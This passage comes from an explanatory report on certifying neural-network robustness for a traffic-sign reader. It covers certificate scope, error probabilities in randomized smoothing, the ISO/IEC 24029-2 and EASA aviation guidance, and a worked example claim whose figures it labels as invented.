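Whether ℓp robustness is a minimal requirement depends on what the attacker can do. Someone who submits image files to an online service can choose every pixel, so the service needs at least this protection. For the sign reader, robustness to pixel noise is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness to stickers or fog. A network could be proven correct along the line of foggy images and still fail for some pattern of noise. A certificate also ends the cycle of attacks and defences only inside the ball, so an attacker can still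 switch to a sticker.

Cullen and colleagues are right that the word "certified" next to a single prediction invites misunderstanding. But they undervalue a successful certificate, which guarantees that an attacker whose changes are known to stay within its radius can't change the prediction. Their argument that certificates help attackers also matters less when the attacker already has the network and can compute the certificates. Most of the disagreement would disappear if researchers reported, with every certificate, which changes it covers and what limit on the attacker it assumes.

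### Error probabilities and the risk budget

Randomized smoothing computes a probability bound for each image, and each bound has some chance of being wrong. If that chance is 0.001, a fleet of cars that certifies a million signs a day could get up to 1,000 wrong bounds a day on average. When the classifier gives every noisy copy of an image the same label, reducing the error probability far below 0.001 takes only a few times as many copies.

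Lowering this error probability hardly changes the total risk until the car has a safe response for uncertified signs. In the example with 9,000 certified images, about 100 out of every 1,000 signs have no certificate, compared with one whose certificate might rest on a wrong bound.

The 95% confidence in the test result is a separate probability. It means that the sampling method would give a lower limit that is too high in about one of twenty repetitions, and it applies even if every certificate is a deterministic proof. A safety argument has to list both probabilities and express them in the same terms as the budget. A budget per hour of driving, for instance, requires the number of signs a car reads per hour and an estimate of how often harmful changes occur, neither of which the certificate provides.

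### What standards and aviation guidance ask for

The main international standard on the subject is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). Its second part, ISO/IEC 24029-2, describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods. The British Standards Institution's catalogue lists the August 2023 edition as current. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

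The standard uses "stability" to mean constancy of the output. A stability criterion must define at least the domain of inputs, the space of outputs and the property the developer expects to hold. The developer must also describe the domain by clearly defined attributes, such as the size of a face in an image or the range of camera angles. The clause on stability sets no norm, radius or pass mark.

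ISO/IEC distinguishes between local and wider claims in the same way as the argument from test images. A local proof does not extend to other samples in the dataset, whereas a stability criterion must hold throughout its domain, not only on a set of examples. Ten thousand proofs, each around one photograph, therefore establish stability only in 10,000 small domains. A claim about all road images also needs statistical evidence.

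Wider proofs are easier when each input has a physical meaning. The standard's example is air traffic collision avoidance, where a developer can state the valid range of every input. The competition's ACAS Xu properties are of this kind. Another problem set, cersyve, requires proofs over the whole range of states of a simulated control system. Proofs this wide are feasible with two to six inputs, but not for images.

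The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules for approving AI systems in aviation, which it summarised for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 (EASA, 2026). EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operating domain, including robustness tests, monitoring in use and a link to the aircraft's safety assessment. Authorities should ask applicants how they verified the model's robustness and whether the evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions. The amount of evidence should match the risk. The summary does not mention formal methods, so it does not require a certificate or accept one as sufficient.

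The documents behind this summary are at different stages:

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 2, on AI that assists or works with people | March 2024 | published guidance |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on AI trustworthiness | November 2025 | proposal |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03, which adds advanced automation | June 2026 | draft for comment |

EASA wrote the 2025 proposal in response to the EU's AI Act and intends it to become a framework for several areas of aviation. It opened the 2026 draft to comments for ten weeks and describes that draft as the last concept paper under its current plan. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for each area.

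In April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, published a technical report called *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. Collins Aerospace cites it in the competition report when explaining why it contributed networks that predict the remaining life of mechanical parts. The company describes checks of correctness and robustness as a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions. Besides robustness, its problems cover monotonicity and "if-then" properties, which require the prediction to stay within an expected range when the inputs are within given limits. The joint report is a study and does not oblige applicants to use formal methods.

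EASA's treatment of AI-based tools suggests how an authority might view a verifier. Such a tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently checks its output. If people rely on the output without that check, it should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. A verifier is ordinary software, but the same reasoning favours one that produces proofs that a separate program can check.

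### A complete claim

The next table fills in a claim for the traffic-sign reader. The figures are invented, and the 90% certified accuracy is far above what current networks reach on CIFAR-10 at this radius.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Camera noise of up to 8 grey levels in any colour value does not make the car misread a sign. |
| Norm, radius and units | ℓ∞, 8/255, on camera pixels scaled from 0 to 1, before resizing and standardisation |
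| Model | Version 4.2, identified by the fingerprint of its file, with resizing and standardisation as its first layers, in single precision on the car's processor |
| Inputs | 10,000 labelled daylight images of German signs, drawn at random from the fleet's recordings after training ended |
| Guarantee for each image | Deterministic proof of the correct class, with an allowance for the network's rounding |
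| Results | 9,000 correct and proven, 600 misclassified or with a counterexample, 400 undecided |
| Conclusion | With 95% confidence, the network is correct and provably robust on at least 89.5% of images from the same source. |
| Changes not covered | Stickers, rotation, fog, night, signs from other countries |
| Response to the rest | The car certifies each image before using the answer, and keeps to the lower possible speed limit when the proof fails. |

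The last row is realistic only if the proof takes a fraction of a second. If the manufacturer used randomized smoothing instead, it would have to certify an ℓ2 radius of about 3.5, assuming the network receives 64 × 64 images and resizing does not enlarge the noise. It would then list the smoothed classifier, including its noise level and number of votes, in the model row, and the error probability for each image in the guarantee row.
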